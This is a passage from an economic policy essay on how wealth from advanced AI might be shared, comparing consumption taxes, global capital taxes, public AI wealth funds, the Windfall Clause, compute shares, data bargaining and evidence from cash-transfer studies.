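public stake = 1 − 0.975^t

That is 22% after ten years and just over half after 28. But people who need money will sell. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, partly through rigged auctions. A ban on selling would keep ownership broad, but it would leave poor people with an asset they could not use in an emergency.

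### Taxing what people buy

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely mainly on taxing purchases for as long as people remain the economy's main consumers, because a constant tax on purchases does not discourage saving. With a 37.5% tax, someone with $1,375 can buy goods worth $1,000 today. If they invest the money for a year at 10%, they can buy goods worth $1,100, which is still a 10% gain. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 5%. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a 37.5% tax on purchases would raise about as much as all American taxes do now.

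A "token tax" on the output of AI models fits this approach if only final customers pay it. If businesses paid it too, a bakery might keep doing its accounts by hand even though AI could do them more cheaply. Taxes on chips or robots would similarly discourage companies from building them. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds an exception in its model, where taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start considering manual jobs.

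Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later economy in which AI systems own the capital and spend much of what they produce on their own goals. A tax on human purchases would miss most of that output, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is

tax rate = 1 − β

where β is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. The model assumes that AI systems controlling nearly the whole economy would still pay their taxes, which is a much harder problem than choosing the rate.

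### The case for taxing capital worldwide

A tax on purchases could support everyone and still leave a few people owning everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would concentrate ownership in this way. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated more capital, each extra machine earned less, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, and workers became more valuable.

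If robots could build and operate other robots, owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers, and nearly all income would go to those owners. People's incomes would then depend on what they owned when automation arrived. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. Much of poorer people's wealth is in their homes, which would be of little use in an automated economy.

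The gap would then keep widening. Suppose a rich family earns 10% a year because it can invest in private AI companies, while a poorer family earns 8%. If both reinvest everything, the ratio between their fortunes doubles every 38 years. Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They accept that it would slow growth.

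The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. He argues that this requires either machines that perfectly substitute for people in every task or capital that grows forever. Capital stops growing if the return on a new machine falls below what investors need. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and investors want another 3%, every new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many already exist.

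Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers will invest only if they keep 4% after tax. With a 50% tax on capital income, a machine has to earn 8%, so companies build fewer machines. Workers then produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing.

This is a serious problem while most people live on wages, but it matters much less once hardly anyone does, the situation Trammell and Patel describe. A government could therefore rely on consumption taxes during the transition and tax capital more heavily as wages lose importance.

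Other economists object that inequality matters only when it affects what people can consume. *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz's review of the debate, reports that Tom Holden would therefore tax consumption. In a reply added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on purchases, with the revenue paid out equally, would do less economic damage, but it would still let a few people end up with all the capital. Anyone worried about power has reason to care about this even if everyone lives well, because a founder who never sells shares pays no consumption tax on them and keeps all the votes they carry.

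### Capital that moves, and countries without AI companies

A country that raised its tax on capital while others did not could lose capital quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after just over eight years. At a 100% return, this takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel add that fully automated factories could go almost anywhere, because they would not need local workers.

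Countries already find it difficult to cooperate on taxes. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. In January 2026, under American pressure, they exempted multinationals based in the United States from much of it.

Countries without an AI company would have even less to tax. Poorer countries have grown by combining their workers with imported machines and methods, but this would stop working if machines no longer needed workers. Trammell and Patel doubt that natural resources could make up the difference, since they bring in only about 5% of world income.

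*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models what happens when foreigners own a country's AI. Income that used to go to local workers goes to the foreign owners as profit, which they use to buy more of the country's capital. In the model, they end up owning about 70% of that capital, or nearly all of it if AI companies take over whole jobs instead of assisting workers.

A country can tax its residents' AI purchases even if the seller is abroad. However, businesses can normally reclaim the value-added tax they pay, so a value-added tax on AI would fall mostly on households. Taxing the foreign company's sales directly would raise more money but could provoke its government. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies' digital revenue after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

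Countries can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does. Poor countries have less money to invest, and a company's home government could freeze their shares in a dispute. In August 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves after the Taliban took over.

### Public funds and who would run them

The most far-reaching American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026. The bill would transfer half the ownership of the largest AI companies to the public, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune reports that the bill would apply to AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million. Sanders expects the fund to pay out 5% of its value a year, about $1,000 for each American.

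An AI company that loses money is unlikely to pay dividends of 5%, so the fund might have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year to pay people, the public's stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years.

A transfer like this is like a one-time tax on existing capital, which Korinek and Lockwood note does not discourage investment if nobody expects it. But investors may fear that the government will do it again. Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square warned that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

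The bill would also give the government voting rights and seats on company boards. The president would nominate the seven commissioners who run the fund, and the Senate would confirm them. A president with a loyal Senate could therefore gain great influence over every leading AI developer, which would make it easier to seize power with an AI company's help. Calling the commission independent may not be enough to prevent this. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the FTC, although the law allowed him to remove them only for specific failings.

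If the fund gave up its votes, the remaining owners would gain power. Without the votes from the public's half of the shares, an investor with just over a quarter of all the shares would have a majority of the remaining votes. When the US government bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board in most cases, which made the managers more secure. Citizens could instead cast the fund's votes themselves or elect the people who cast them.

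Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government that owned AI companies would have a motive to make sure they never fail and to regulate them lightly. If a safety rule cut their value by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may welcome public ownership as insurance against regulation and losses.

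OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes a milder proposal, which includes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. The fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. A fund with varied investments would lose less from a rule that hurt AI developers, so the government would have less reason to protect them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

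AInauten's *OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its equity* (2026) reports that in July Altman offered 5% of OpenAI to a national fund and suggested that other AI companies give similar stakes. Law4Startups' *OpenAI offers equity to US Government* values the offer at $42.6 billion. Divided equally, that would give each adult about $160 once, or about $8 a year if the fund instead paid out 5% annually.

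The Trump administration is divided over whether the government should own AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that it could lead to nationalisation, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to cash payments. This means giving people assets before those assets gain value. A 2025 law already does this on a small scale by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The child owns the account, so a later government could not end the benefit just by leaving it out of the budget.

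### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise to give away part of their future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract in which AI developers agree to donate a share of any profits so large that they would require a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The share rises with profits, as in an income tax, but the brackets depend on the size of the world economy. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.9% of that year's world output of $268 trillion.

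| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits. That is about $49 for each of the 10 billion people who may be alive by then. Today a company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed roughly $120 billion.

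The Windfall Clause needs no new tax law, and the money could go to people in any country. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall but think it would be easier to persuade a few companies than a political majority. They calculated that signing would cost a company only about $650 million in today's terms if it had a 1% chance of windfall profits, but $13 billion if it had a 20% chance. AI companies therefore become harder to persuade as they come closer to earning a windfall.

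A company can remove a limit it adopted voluntarily, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profits going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company. The non-profit will get more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but it is no longer entitled to all profits above a cap. A binding contract would be stronger if many beneficiaries could enforce it and the company could not change it alone.

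### Shares of compute and bargaining over data

In 2024 Altman suggested that people might receive a share of an advanced model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. A person could use it to run a business or to check what a government was doing. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips. If the world's population shared these equally, each person would get only about three and a half minutes a day on one chip, worth $53 a year at $2.50 an hour.

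These shares of compute would become more valuable if compute grew quickly and one chip could do a person's job. But the chips would still sit in someone else's data centre, and its owner could cut people off. People would be more independent if they could move their shares between providers, which again requires several providers.

Another approach is to charge AI developers for the information they need. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that writers, researchers and other people who produce information bargain as a group. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion without the work of a million writers, but only $10 without the work of any one of them. The developer would pay a writer negotiating alone at most $10, but it would pay up to $1,000 each if all the writers bargained together.

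A trusted organisation would hold the members' data and negotiate the price, the permitted uses and what the developer must report. Competition law is an obstacle because joint pricing by people who sell similar work can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to state that such groups are legal. The groups would also need better ways to estimate how much particular data improves a model.

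Authors acting together won a settlement in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to end a class action, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. But their bargaining power came from the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was legal. Other developers can avoid that liability by buying the books.

Bargaining over data gives people something to withhold, which a cash payment does not. However, they can withhold only new data, because developers already have copies of the old. Developers also rely less on human writing than they used to. After AGI, people's remaining advantage might be information that AI cannot produce, such as medical records or customers' preferences.

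### What happens when people receive cash

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment trends before the dividend. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Extra spending by residents may have created enough jobs to make up for people who worked less.

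A trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped fund, tested much larger payments. It randomly chose 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or moderate incomes. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, a difference equal to roughly an eighth of the payments.

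Most recipients therefore kept working, and much of the extra time went to leisure. Neither study can show what people would do if there were no jobs, or how prices would change if the whole country received $1,000 a month.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), by David Broockman and colleagues, found that the OpenResearch payments had little effect on political participation or on most political views. This is evidence against the idea that money alone soon gives people more political influence. It is weaker evidence about a permanent income, because recipients knew the payments would end after three years. The trial did not test whether people with a secure income would be more willing to refuse an illegal order.

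A longer study by Randall Akee and colleagues followed families before and after the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began sharing casino profits with its members. Children from poorer families that received the money were more likely to vote as adults, but the payments did not change how often their parents voted. A permanent income may therefore increase political participation, but too slowly to help during a rapid transition to AGI.

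### Whether recipients could stop someone from ending the payments

A person can receive a good income without having any power over whoever pays it. Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that if people have no leverage, payments to them are charity. Owners of AI might continue the payments out of kindness, especially since this would cost them little in a very rich economy, but recipients could do nothing if the owners changed their minds.

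Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but it does not guarantee the dividend, and voter support has not fully protected it. In 1999 more than 80% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Walker's popularity suffered, and he abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018. His successor had promised full dividends, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula required.

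Universal payments give people a shared interest in defending them. Alaskans could organise because almost everyone received the dividend, whereas recipients in the OpenResearch trial lived among people who received nothing. But the Alaskans' influence came from their votes, and they would have had little protection if the governor could ignore elections.

| Arrangement | Who could end it | What recipients could do |
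|---|---|---|
| Payments from the yearly budget | A legislative majority, or a president who withholds the money | Vote and protest |
| Payments that the constitution guarantees | Enough legislators or voters to amend it, or a ruler who ignores the courts | Vote, protest and sue |
| Payments from an independent fund | Its managers, or a government that replaces them or takes the assets | Sue, and replace the managers if the rules allow it |
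| Individually owned shares with votes | Directors who stop dividends, or a government that seizes the shares | Replace the directors, sue or sell |

A constitutional guarantee would make payments harder to stop, but a fixed dollar amount would lose value to inflation. If prices rose by 5% a year, a guaranteed $1,000 would after ten years buy only what $614 buys now. A fixed share of national income would keep its value better. The guarantee would also have to cover eligibility, so that a government could not exclude its opponents. Altman's 2021 essay suggested a constitutional cap on the levy, to stop people from voting themselves ever larger payments, but recipients would also need a minimum levy.

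An independent fund could keep paying when the yearly budget is short, but governments often take such money in a crisis. Ireland used most of its national pension reserve to rescue banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A fund would be safer if it held assets in several countries and if courts, regional governments and citizens each chose some of its managers. Giving individuals their own accounts doesn't always protect the money either. In 2008 Argentina's congress voted to take over the private pension accounts of more than nine million people in exchange for a promise of state pensions.

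Voting shares are the only arrangement in the table that also gives people some control over the AI company. But small shareholders, like the investors in Bostrom's model, might own much of a company and still have few votes. Millions of people with one share each would also need organisations to coordinate their votes. And if the company's AI obeyed the chief executive instead of the board, winning a vote might have no effect.

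Trammell and Patel suggest that the capacity for destruction could be another source of power after AGI, though they hope it would be too small to bring down the world. People no longer needed for production might still have enough of it to "demand a say" in how the law distributes resources. Basing a basic income on this threat would be dangerous, because a government could use the threat to justify watching everyone, and a person able to threaten the rich could threaten anyone else too.

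Public ownership is safer to set up before AGI, while governments still need workers' taxes and companies still need their labour. Korinek and Lockwood also recommend acquiring shares early, because the shares work like insurance. They should become much more valuable if AI replaces most people's jobs, and if AI disappoints, the public gains little but most people still have jobs. If a fund starts early, its managers and voting rules can also be chosen while workers still have some bargaining power.
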